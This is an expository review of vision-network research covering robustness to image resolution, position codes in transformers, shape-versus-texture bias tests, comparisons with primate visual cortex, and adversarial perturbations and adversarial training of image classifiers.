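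For larger images, retuning recovers all the lost accuracy. The retuned network scored 79.0% at 384 pixels, beating a network trained at 384 pixels from the start, and took less than half as long to train. The earlier layers must already have been producing good features for these images, but the old classifier could not use them properly.

Small images are a different matter. Going from 224 to 64 pixels cost the original network 47.6 points. A network trained at 64 pixels still scored 13.8 points below 77.0%, which is roughly the price of having less detail and fewer positions to work with. Retuning recovered 12.3 points. The remaining 21.5 points are neither missing information nor a badly adjusted readout, so they must come from the earlier layers, whose features suit larger objects. (This split is rough, since a network trained on small images differs in other ways too.)

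In *Resolution Switchable Networks for Runtime Efficient Image Recognition*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2020) built a network that handles several image sizes by sharing its filters across sizes and giving each size its own batch normalisation layers. Training on five sizes together raised accuracy at the four larger ones but lowered it at 96 pixels. One such network classified 14.2% of the test images correctly at 192 pixels but not at 96, and the reverse was true for 3.8%.

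### Losing detail and nothing else

In the experiments above, detail, object size and the number of positions changed together. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) isolated the loss of detail by shrinking images to 128, 64, 32 or 16 pixels across and then enlarging them to each model's input size. They measured zero-shot accuracy on 15 datasets for 66 networks from 10 families of models that learn from captioned images, including CLIP.

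Accuracy fell only slightly as resolution dropped to about 64 pixels, then fell faster, and fell steeply below 32. For one version of EVA-CLIP, average accuracy over the 15 datasets was 69.6% at full size, 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 and 28.1% at 16. Many of the errors were near misses, such as "vulture" for a bald eagle or "balloon" for a bubble, although Pathak and colleagues support this with examples rather than a count.

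To compare models, they start from relative robustness, $\gamma_n = A_n / A_{\text{full}}$, the same ratio that Ponnock calls effective robustness. Here $A_n$ is accuracy after shrinking to $n$ pixels and $A_{\text{full}}$ is accuracy at full size. The ratio rewards models that were never any good. On a dataset of 100 aircraft types, where guessing gets 1%, a small version of a model called ALBEF scored 2.7% at full size and 1% at 16 pixels. Its relative robustness was 37%, among the highest in the study, though it was guessing. Pathak and colleagues therefore multiply the ratio by a factor that vanishes when full-size accuracy is near chance:

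$$\Gamma_n = \gamma_n \left(1 - e^{-200\,(A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{chance}})^2}\right)$$

This lowers ALBEF's score from 37% to about 2% and barely affects the score of a model with 70% accuracy at full size. It does not fix every case, because a model that falls from 60% accuracy to pure guessing on a ten-class dataset would still score 17%.

Larger models were more robust on average, and CLIP's convolutional networks were the least robust. The quality of the training data seemed to matter more than its quantity, since models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B dataset were mostly more robust than those trained on LAION-2B, which has over 500 million more images. Fine-tuned versions of ALBEF and BLIP were less robust than the originals, mainly because of their results on two datasets, one of them the aircraft dataset. Models built for larger inputs, such as 336 pixels, also did worse than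 their 224-pixel counterparts, perhaps because the software had to stretch the tiny image further. These comparisons are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment because the released models often differ in several ways at once.

Inside one EVA-CLIP network, shrinking the image disturbed the early layers more than the deep ones. To test a remedy based on this, the researchers froze the network and added small trainable corrections to every patch before each layer, trained so that a shrunken image would give the same final features as the full-size one. Corrections that began in the early layers helped more than ones that began later. The gains at 16 pixels were modest, from 28.1% to 31.3% for EVA-CLIP and from 23.4% to 30.2% for a similar model, while performance at full size fell by 0.6 and 1.5 points. The benefit of starting early fits the ResNet-50 result at 64 pixels, where the part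 of the loss that retuning could not repair also lay before the last layers. Although the deep features changed less, even a small shift in them can be enough to change the network's answer from eagle to vulture.

Torralba (2009) found in *How many pixels make an image?* that people could identify the kind of scene in colour thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels. They could also name several of the objects, including some that they could not recognise in isolation, so they must have been using the rest of the scene. These results are not directly comparable with EVA-CLIP's 53.5% at the same size, because Pathak and colleagues tested no people and their 15 datasets include tasks like telling aircraft types apart, which most people could not do at any resolution. People have also had a lifetime of practice with distant and out-of-focus objects, and training on blurred images may give networks similar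 practice.

### How transformers accept images of any size

The convolutional part of a ResNet can process an image of any size. Vision transformers are harder to adapt to new sizes. Self-attention on its own ignores where in the image a patch came from, so designers add a position code to each patch. Traditionally, this code is a list of numbers learned separately for each place in the grid. A network trained on a grid of 16 by 16 patches therefore has no codes for the extra places in a grid of 32 by 32.

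One way round this is to cut large images into tiles of the training size. *SAIL-VL2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a network that takes images of 448 by 448 pixels, divided into 1,024 patches, and processes each tile of a larger image separately. A second network in the report resizes its grid of learned codes to fit the image by interpolating between neighbouring codes.

*Rotary* position codes avoid the learned list. The network rotates pairs of numbers in a patch's features by an angle that depends on the patch's row and column. When self-attention compares two patches, only the difference between the angles matters. That difference depends on the offset between the patches, which is defined on a grid of any size. In *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024), these codes beat learned ones on images larger than the training size of 224 pixels. DINOv3, the 2025 successor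 to DINOv2, combines rotary codes with random rescaling. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), it places the patches in a box with coordinates from −1 to 1 and rescales the box during training by a random factor between 0.5 and 2, so the network cannot come to depend on one spacing.

With such codes, a network can take an image at its original size and divide it into as many patches as fit. In an example from *Native Visual Understanding* (2025), a model divides an image of 336 by 336 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 576 *tokens* (one list of numbers per patch). It then merges the tokens in groups of four and passes the resulting 144 to a language model.

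A network that accepts images of any size may not produce the same features at every size. In *C-RADIOv4 (Tech Report)*, Ranzinger, Heinrich and colleagues (2026) train a single network to reproduce the features of several others, its teachers. In an early version, some teachers supplied features for small images and another for large ones. The network learned to produce one kind of representation at low resolution and another at high resolution, because this lowered its training loss. Ranzinger and colleagues call this "mode switching". The problem disappeared when every teacher supplied targets at both resolutions.

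C-RADIOv4, the 2026 version, was trained on images of ten sizes, from 128 to 1,152 pixels. A linear probe that labels every part of a scene scored 55.2 on its features at 512 pixels, 57.0 at 1,024 and 57.7 at 1,536, which is larger than any size used in training. DINOv3 reached similar scores after an extra phase of training on mixed sizes, for which *DINOv3* (2025) cites Touvron and colleagues. Larger images improved DINOv3's features for individual patches but worsened its features for the image as a whole. When Ranzinger and colleagues classified whole images by their nearest neighbours in DINOv3's features, accuracy fell above 256 pixels.

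### Multimodal models at different sizes

Multimodal language models join an image network to a language model so that people can ask questions about pictures. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these models, from 2024 and 2025, on 1,200 questions, with each image shown at 12 sizes from 112 to 1,344 pixels along its longer side. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose from 36.2% at 112 pixels to 60.7% at 1,008, fell to 58.6% at 1,120, and recovered to 60.9% at 1,232. GPT-4o's score rose from 42.3% to 56.7% with hardly any decline along the way.

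The benchmark measures fluctuation by adding up every change in accuracy between neighbouring sizes:

$$\text{ACE} = \sum_{i=1}^{11} \lvert A_{i+1} - A_i \rvert, \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\text{ACE}}{A_{\text{avg}}}$$

Qwen2.5-VL was the least stable model by this measure, with an ACE of 0.299, and the paper concludes that a lack of robustness to resolution is pervasive. But the sum also counts steady improvement as instability. MiniCPM-o improved or stayed level at every step, so its ACE of 0.222 is simply its total rise. Qwen2.5-VL's falls add up to only 3.1 points, and the sampling error of a single score on 1,200 questions is about 1.4 points, so even these falls may be partly due to chance. Accuracy clearly depends on having enough pixels, but the size of the effect varies a lot with the question. Fitted lines rise by about 37 points per 1,000 pixels for reading text and by less than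 2 for judging the overall content of a picture.

To separate the effect of the number of positions from that of the other two changes, the researchers surrounded 224-pixel images with blank borders. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy was 44.5% without a border, 45.3% with a moderate one and 43.4% with a very wide one. Enlarging the same images to 448 pixels with software that invents plausible detail gave 47.3%, while the real 448-pixel images gave 53.2%. So blank positions made little difference, and most of the benefit of a larger image came from genuine detail.

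They also fine-tuned a small version of Qwen2.5-VL on spatial reasoning questions with a balanced mix of image sizes. Average accuracy over all tasks rose from 48.6% to 50.8%, and RCE fell from 0.461 to 0.433. On the type of question nearest to the training data, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 60.7% and RCE fell from 0.539 to 0.478. This second fall in RCE comes entirely from dividing by a higher average accuracy. Multiplying RCE by average accuracy shows that the absolute swings grew from about 0.24 to 0.29. This calculation treats the values as RCE, as the paper's text does, although the table labels them ACE. For reading text, fluctuation increased and accuracy stayed the same. The paper compares the model only before and after this training, so the gain may come more from the extra spatial questions than from the mix of sizes.

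Averages like these can hide instability in single answers. Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Right, Answering Wrong*, changed images by a single pixel in height or width. Usually this makes no difference to how a model divides up the image, but at certain sizes it switches the model from, say, four tiles to two. Across seven models and four sets of questions, one-pixel changes that caused such a switch turned right answers into wrong ones, or the reverse, 5.6 percentage points more often than those that did not. The researchers then held the image fixed and changed only the division into tiles or tokens. This flipped more answers than changing the pixels did, in all four of the model families they tested this way. (The ResNet-50 had a milder version of the problem, with small drops in accuracy wherever the size of its last grid changed.)

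When a model answered wrongly, its features often still contained the correct answer. Lin and colleagues collected 300 errors that a different division of the same image would correct. In 59% of them, the model could copy out the correct answer from the same features once the researchers told it what to read. Blocking one model's access to the part of the image that held the answer changed 82% of its answers under the division that led to correct answers, but only 38% under the one that led to errors, which suggests that it was already using that region less in the second case. Asking the models to check their answers fixed 18.5% of the errors in which the answer was readable. Fixing nearly all of them required human annotations of where the answer was and, in some cases, a choice that relied on the correct answer itself.

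*ResVision* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a preprint that lists no institution, found a similar gap in a more recent Qwen model. The team showed the model strips of 6 to 20 objects spread over 10 columns of tokens. A linear probe on the image tokens recovered the number of objects every time, but the model's own count was right only 27% of the time with one object per column, and never with more than one. The test used only 15 strips for each number. The preprint also suggests why enlarging a picture can help even though it adds no information. Enlarging by a factor $s$ turns a pattern with spatial frequency $f$ into one with frequency $f/s$, and the image network preserved coarse patterns much better than fine ones.

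## Texture and shape as cues for recognition

Shrinking a photograph of a dog blurs the texture of its fur well before it blurs the dog's outline, so the drop in a network's accuracy depends partly on whether the network uses texture or shape. Researchers cannot tell which it uses from its accuracy on ordinary photographs, because dog fur and dog shapes nearly always appear together. They need images in which the texture matches one kind of object and the shape matches another.

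### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues made such images for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019). The best-known one has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A person or a network labels each image, and the score uses only the answers that match one of the two cues:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

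Suppose a network labels 100 of these images and gives the shape's label 20 times, the texture's label 60 times and some other label 20 times. Its shape bias is 20/80, or 25%. The ImageNet-trained convolutional networks in the 2019 experiments mostly chose the texture, while people nearly always chose the shape. The researchers could raise a network's shape bias by repainting its training photographs in random artistic styles, so that texture no longer gave away the category. (Training that imitates the blurred vision of infants can raise it too.)

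Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) had reached a harsher conclusion shortly before, in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled the silhouettes of 40 objects with the textures of other objects, such as a teapot with a golf ball's dimples, and showed them to the network VGG-19. Its top answer matched the shape for 5 images and the texture for 4. The shape's label ranked 209th of 1,000 on average, whereas people in pilot studies named the shapes easily. The network made some use of shape for manufactured objects, rating the shape's label above the texture's for 14 of 20, compared with only 3 of 20 animals.

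In another experiment, Baker and colleagues disrupted the overall shape of objects but kept the local features of their outlines. Human accuracy fell to 28%, while the networks gave the same labels as before. When the researchers instead changed the outlines locally and kept the overall shape, people had no difficulty, but the networks stopped giving correct answers. The researchers concluded that the networks used the relations between neighbouring edges but had no access to global shape. They tested only VGG-19 and the even older AlexNet, so the result is weak evidence about what later designs can do.

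### Why a high shape bias can mislead

Shape bias is a flawed measure because it rises both when a network gets better at recognizing shape and when it gets worse at recognizing texture. Counting first answers only, VGG-19 identified the shape in only 5 of the 40 images and the texture in 4, yet its shape bias was 5/9, or 56%.

*Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) reports an extreme case in which an untrained AlexNet with random weights has a shape bias of 46.6%. The network names the shape correctly 5.75% of the time, about as often as random guessing among the test's 16 categories would. Guessing matches the shape and the texture about equally often, so it produces a shape bias close to 50%, twice that of the trained network in the worked example.

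A network that reliably labels an image of a cat with elephant skin as "cat" may still be relying on a local feature, such as a single pointed ear, rather than the shape of the whole animal.

### Two objects from the same pieces

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that a network cannot pass by ignoring texture or by spotting one distinctive part. The test uses *object anagrams*, which are pairs of images, such as a wolf and an elephant, made by arranging the same 16 square pieces in two ways.

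An image generator produces both pictures at once. It starts from random noise and removes it in small steps. At each step it computes one change that would make the image more like a wolf, and another that would make the rearranged image more like an elephant. It moves the second change back to the original positions and applies the two together, so the same pieces gradually form both pictures.

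The *configural shape score* (CSS) is the share of pairs for which a network $f$ labels both images correctly:

$$\text{CSS}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[ f(x_i^{(1)}) = y_i^{(1)} \text{ and } f(x_i^{(2)}) = y_i^{(2)} \right]$$

Here $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ are the two images of pair $i$, and the $y$ terms are their correct labels. There are nine categories, so random guessing gets both right 1 time in 81, or about 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give both images the same label and score zero.

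Doshi and colleagues tested 86 pretrained networks, including these:

| Network | What it learned from | CSS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels, seeing only small windows | 5.5 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet labels | 23.6 |
| The same transformer with rotary position codes | ImageNet labels | 51.4 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B/14) | images alone | 61.1 |
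| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | images with captions | 77.8 |
| EVA-CLIP (ViT-G/14) | images with captions | 77.8 |

The best networks scored close to humans. ImageNet accuracy does not explain the differences between networks, since the transformer that scored 23.6% and the SigLIP network that scored 77.8% have similar accuracy, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Shape bias explains the differences only in part, with a correlation of 0.64 across the networks. Three methods raised shape bias a great deal but hardly changed the CSS: training on repainted photographs, training on images altered to fool the network, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their signals.

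The BagNet results make it unlikely that networks rely on the seams, where a particular pair of pieces meets. BagNet units cover windows of at most 33 pixels, which is enough to straddle a seam, yet the three versions scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. BagNets are weaker classifiers in general, but the best of them still gets 61% on ImageNet.

To find out how the successful networks achieve their scores, the researchers restricted self-attention one layer at a time. In DINOv2, the CSS dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when it could draw only on patches further away. The transformer with a CSS of 23.6% depended much less on attention between distant patches.

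Similarity between features follows much the same pattern. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces have more similar features than two wolves made of different pieces. Past the middle of the network, the two wolves have more similar features, and by the last layers sharing the same pieces makes no difference. This reversal never happens in ResNet-50. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the successful networks preserve information about each patch's position into deeper layers, while their representation of the patch's content includes more and more information about its surroundings. This is consistent with the gain from rotary codes, which give self-attention the distance between two patches.

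Doshi and colleagues mainly credit the training objective. DINOv2, for instance, learns to give a small crop of an image the same description that another copy of the network gives to a larger crop, which encourages it to relate parts to wholes. But the top networks also learned from far larger collections than ImageNet, and comparing released models cannot fully separate the effects of objective and data. The same caution applies to the link between CSS and robustness. A network's CSS correlates more strongly than its shape bias with its accuracy on noisy images (0.81 versus 0.62) and with how far it relies on the object rather than the background (0.76 versus 0.32).

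### Where networks still fall short on shape

In a September 2026 study, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks. According to news.at's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories, for example by leaving only a black silhouette or only a sample of fur with no outline. The networks consistently did worse than people when given only the silhouette. Networks trained on images with captions were more human-like overall, but lost that advantage when the test isolated or disrupted the overall shape.

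In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled outlines with many small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most of the networks labelled cats and butterflies as "crossword puzzle", "chain mail" or "nematode".

Differences between the two tests could explain why this result seems to conflict with the near-human anagram scores. The anagrams have a plain painted texture that matches no category, and the scoring considers only nine objects. The crosses resemble things that have their own ImageNet labels, and "chain mail" is not an absurd description of a cat-shaped piece of mesh. A network could represent the whole shape and still classify the image by its texture. Baker and colleagues raised this possibility in 2018, warning that a network might contain latent information about shape that other cues overshadow when it classifies an image.

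In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks highly fragmented pictures of everyday objects such as bananas and shovels, and the great majority of the networks failed. However, inner contours, shading and shadows also convey shape, as *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) notes, so a poor result on silhouettes may understate how well a network represents the shape of a solid object.

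### Texture in the visual cortex

People rely heavily on shape, but the brain areas behind object recognition may not. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) compared natural images of objects with scrambles, synthetic images that contain similar visual features in a different arrangement. People are extremely sensitive to this difference, but activity in their category-selective cortex, the regions that respond most strongly to particular kinds of object, did not separate natural images from scrambles, although it did separate one category from another. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks were similarly insensitive to the arrangement.

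A brain scan could miss individual neurons that register the arrangement, so researchers have also recorded from monkeys with electrodes. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* reports recordings from macaque inferior temporal cortex (IT) while the animals viewed unfamiliar objects that varied independently in shape, texture and pose. IT responses depended on both shape and texture, but a decoder could read out texture more accurately. The researchers also used the responses in a matching test, where one option shared the sample's shape and the other its texture. The responses consistently grouped images by texture, about as strongly as the networks did.

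These responses still contained shape information. The matching game measures which differences dominate the overall activity. A later stage could give more weight to the neurons that carry shape, much as weighted sums pick out one object from a mixed population in DiCarlo and colleagues' account. The researchers themselves suggest that the shape preference in perception needs further computation, perhaps downstream of IT.

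Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, searched for images that activate macaque neurons using two image generators. DeePSim makes texture-like patterns without coherent objects, while BigGAN makes photorealistic objects. After each batch of images, a search program used the neuron's firing rates to propose new images that might make it fire more. A run counted as a success if firing rose clearly above its starting level.

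| Area | Successful runs, texture-like images | Successful runs, object-like images |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior IT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

DeePSim can reproduce arbitrary photographs more faithfully than BigGAN, so it can search more freely for whatever a neuron responds to. This probably contributes to its lead in V1 and V4, and makes the near-tie in posterior IT more striking. For one site in posterior IT, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature on grass. The creature's neck had a similar curved edge, so the neuron apparently responded to the curve rather than the bird.

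Posterior IT also changed its preference within a single response, responding more to the texture-like images at first and favouring object-based features later. Units in convolutional networks showed no such balance between the generators and preferred DeePSim's images at every layer tested, even the one that classifies objects. "Texture-like" therefore means somewhat different things in IT and in these networks, and averaging over the whole response could miss part of the difference.

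### Agreement through shared texture

If networks and brains both encode a lot of local texture, that could explain much of the networks' success at predicting brain responses, even if they recognise objects differently. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures* by removing the objects and keeping the texture.

Their method relies on a *Gram matrix*, which records how often a network's features occur together in an image:

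$$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im} F_{jm}$$

$F_{im}$ is the activity of feature $i$ at position $m$. The sum runs over all positions, so the Gram matrix $G$ records that brown patches and fine diagonal edges tend to coincide, but not where they do. A program then adjusts the pixels of a random image until its Gram matrices match those of a photograph. The resulting image has the photograph's texture but no recognisable object.

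Loke and colleagues recorded EEG (electrical activity at the scalp) from 57 people who viewed 200 photographs, a texture version of each, and a version with only the object. They fed the same images to five kinds of network and tested how well the similarities between images in a network predicted the similarities in the EEG. When people viewed the original photographs, the networks' features for the texture versions predicted the EEG almost as well as their features for the photographs. The networks predicted the EEG best when people viewed the textures.

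The arrangement of parts added very little to the networks' predictions. This result partly reflects the five networks tested, four of which were convolutional and none of which belonged to the families with the highest anagram scores. Scalp electrodes also blend signals from many brain areas, and the volunteers passively viewed each image for only a tenth of a second. Their signals might have depended more on arrangement if they had been asked to name the objects.

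*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) extends the claim in its title to human visual processing. It starts from the observation that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict neural responses better, which would be odd if shared recognition were the reason for the match. In *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment*, networks with recognition accuracies from 27% to 53% predicted EEG about equally well, and early layers predicted it better than the deeper layers that specialise in categories. The preprint instead attributes the match to basic parsing of the scene, such as separating objects from their background. Early layers represent local texture as well as the edges that such parsing needs, so the layer result fits both explanations.

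*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (de Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that the networks that best predict the brain also organise textures most like people do, as might be expected if shared texture is the reason for the match. The researchers computed Gram matrices in 12 convolutional networks for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 kinds of texture, such as "striped", "woven" and "blotchy", and used a program to group the images by similarity. The best grouping captured about 2.7 of the 5.5 bits of information needed to recover the human categories. A network's performance on this did not correlate significantly with its Brain-Score, a collection of tests of similarity to primate vision ($r = -0.17$ for the neural tests). With only 12 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant,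 so the study could have missed a moderate relationship.

This does not refute the shared-texture explanation. A network and a brain area can carry the same local statistics even if neither organises them as people do when they call something "woven". That judgement may depend on how the strands run across a larger area. De Paolis and colleagues also suspect that texture perception depends on integrating context. In *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026), three vision transformers were better than a convolutional network at predicting how well people recognise textures, which would make sense if the wider exchange of information in transformers matters here too.

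People also use texture to recognise objects. *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* reports that people can distinguish some categories from texture versions alone, most easily when the categories are broad and the objects natural. Fur, for example, is good evidence of an animal. But people can also recognise the animal from its outline, and they immediately notice when its parts are in the wrong places. The responses of IT and of many networks reflect those abilities only weakly, so a network's responses to ordinary photographs can match those of IT and still differ from the judgements of the person looking at them.

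Anagrams could allow a stricter comparison between networks and the brain. A brain area that encodes whole objects should respond more similarly to two wolves made of different pieces than to a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. The late layers of EVA-CLIP show this pattern, but those of ResNet-50 do not. A score based on ordinary photographs might barely distinguish the two networks.

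## Adversarial images and metamers

A network that labels a cat with elephant skin "elephant" is using something that people can see, but some errors are stranger. A network may be too *sensitive*, in which case a barely visible change to a photograph of a dog can switch its answer to "clock". It may also be too *invariant*, and produce nearly the same features for a photograph of a dog and a square of coloured static. One network can have both faults, because it can respond too strongly to some changes and too weakly to others. Ordinary test photographs rarely reveal either fault, so researchers search for images that do.

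### How tiny changes add up

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, chosen to raise the network's loss as much as possible:

$$\delta^{*} = \underset{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is the loss, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. A program can search for $\delta$ much as training searches for weights, except that it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

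Researchers measure the size of a perturbation in two main ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 4/255 means that no pixel value may change by more than 4 of the 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Turning one black pixel white has an $\ell_2$ size of 1.73, and two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. A change of $\ell_2$ size 1 spread evenly over a 224×224-pixel image alters each value by less than one brightness step.

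To see why such small changes matter, take a unit that simply computes a weighted sum of its inputs. The perturbation moves the response furthest when every $\delta_i$ has size $\epsilon$ and the same sign as its weight $w_i$:

$$\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \sum_i w_i \delta_i = \epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Suppose the unit has 10,000 inputs between 0 and 1, every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. The change to each input moves the response by only 0.001, but together the changes move it by $0.01 \times 10{,}000 \times 0.1 = 10$. If the inputs normally vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, the response has a standard deviation of 2.5, so this is a shift of four standard deviations. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the response by about 0.1. A network can therefore tolerate a fair amount of random noise and still fail under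 a much smaller chosen change.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in 2015. Many deep networks behave almost linearly over small changes to the input, even though they are not linear overall, so a similar calculation applies to them.

The arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces weights that are so easy to exploit. Ilyas and colleagues suggested a reason, which *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) summarises as networks using features that are predictive but not causal. A faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels might be slightly more common in photographs of dogs than of cats. Using any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the training loss, so the network learns to use it whether or not people do. A perturbation that replaces the dog pattern with the cat pattern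 then changes useful evidence that the network relies on, while a person still sees a dog.

### Adversarial training and its cost

The usual remedy is *adversarial training*. For each training photograph, the program first searches for a perturbation that raises the loss, and then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the original label anyway:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \right]$$

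where $\theta$ stands for all the weights. This forces the network to give up patterns that a small perturbation can erase, including some that were useful on ordinary photographs, so its ordinary accuracy usually falls. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, cite a loss of about 7.9% for an early version on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-pixel images in ten classes.

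*VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design, and finds that the robust ones are still substantially less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. One of the most robust networks it lists, a large transformer, classifies 78.8% of ordinary photographs correctly, and 62.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, at a limit of 4/255. Eleven other robust classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) score between 69.6% and 79.1% on ordinary photographs, and between 38.8% and 53.6% under the same attacks.

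Training against stronger perturbations can worsen the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 experiment in which it lowered one method's ordinary accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised its accuracy under AutoAttack only from 50.7% to 50.9%.

### Monkey neurons and robust networks

Many researchers assumed that the primate visual system was far more robust than any of these networks. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, tested the assumption on 21 recording sites in macaque IT. For each site $i$ they estimated

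$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\, \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \big| r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta) \big| \right]$$

where $r_i$ is the site's response and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to unaltered photographs. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ makes it possible to compare spikes per second with the arbitrary units of a network.

Nobody can calculate how a neuron's firing depends on each pixel, so the researchers fitted a network to the recorded responses and used it to design perturbations. They showed these to the monkey, refitted the network to the new responses, and repeated this over six days. The smallest perturbations shifted the neurons' responses 2.7 times as far on the last day as on the second.

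The IT sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in a standard ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true difference between IT and the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because the researchers could search the networks directly but had only an approximate model of the neurons, and with a better model they could only have found larger effects in IT.

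The neurons' category preferences were also easy to overturn. One site responded weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of size 2.5 made it respond to dog pictures as strongly as to its preferred category. Across 17 sites, the average size needed was 4.0. At size 10, pictures from the least preferred categories drove the sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the most preferred ones. Human volunteers asked whether two images were identical could barely detect perturbations of size 1, answering correctly 51% of the time when guessing would give 50%.

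Guo and colleagues ask how primate vision can seem so robust when its neurons are so sensitive. They suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than it seems, or that some unknown mechanism may correct the errors, either across the IT population or in a later area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022) reply in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* that there is no real paradox. They argue that it arises only if one assumes that a few IT neurons carry the object's category, and that the results refute this assumption. Robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system, so the recordings imply nothing about the robustness of perception as a whole.

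A simple calculation supports their general point that a decision can be much more or less stable than the neurons it depends on. Suppose a later area recognises dogs by adding up the responses of 300 independent neurons with equal weights, each with a standard deviation of 1. The sum has a standard deviation of about 17. A perturbation that moves one neuron by 3 shifts the sum by only 0.17 standard deviations, so the decision hardly changes. But a perturbation that moves all 300 neurons by 0.2 in the same direction shifts the sum by 60, or about 3.5 standard deviations, which can change the decision.

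The comment is less convincing on two other points. It assumes that the perturbed pictures did not fool the monkey, which nobody tested. Guo and colleagues had themselves written that the field no longer regards single IT neurons as pure category detectors.

Later recordings suggest that the IT population is not protected against all subtle image changes. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, designed such changes to shift the activity of about ten IT sites at once in a chosen direction. In three monkeys, the intended shift averaged 2.7 standard deviations, about two and a half times the unintended shift. The network used to design the images predicted larger effects than were measured, but its predictions ranked fairly well which directions would be easy. Ten sites are a tiny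 part of IT, and the researchers did not test what the monkeys perceived.

### Images that sway people

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested how adversarial perturbations affect the way people categorise images. Volunteers saw an image for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab. Perturbations designed with a standard ResNet-50 hardly affected their choices. With perturbations of the same size designed with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90% of answers no longer named the original category at an $\ell_2$ size of 30. When the perturbations targeted a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Blending in part of a photograph from the target category, within the same size limit, had no effect.

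These changes are visible. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by about 20 of the 255 brightness steps, and people can see cat-like features appear on the dog. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this experiment, had earlier cited a demonstration that anyone can fool people within a size limit slightly above 20 by pasting in a small object. The experiment is better evidence that the adversarially trained network has found features that people also use. *L-WISE* (2024) instead uses such networks to strengthen the distinguishing features of images so that people can learn difficult categories more easily.

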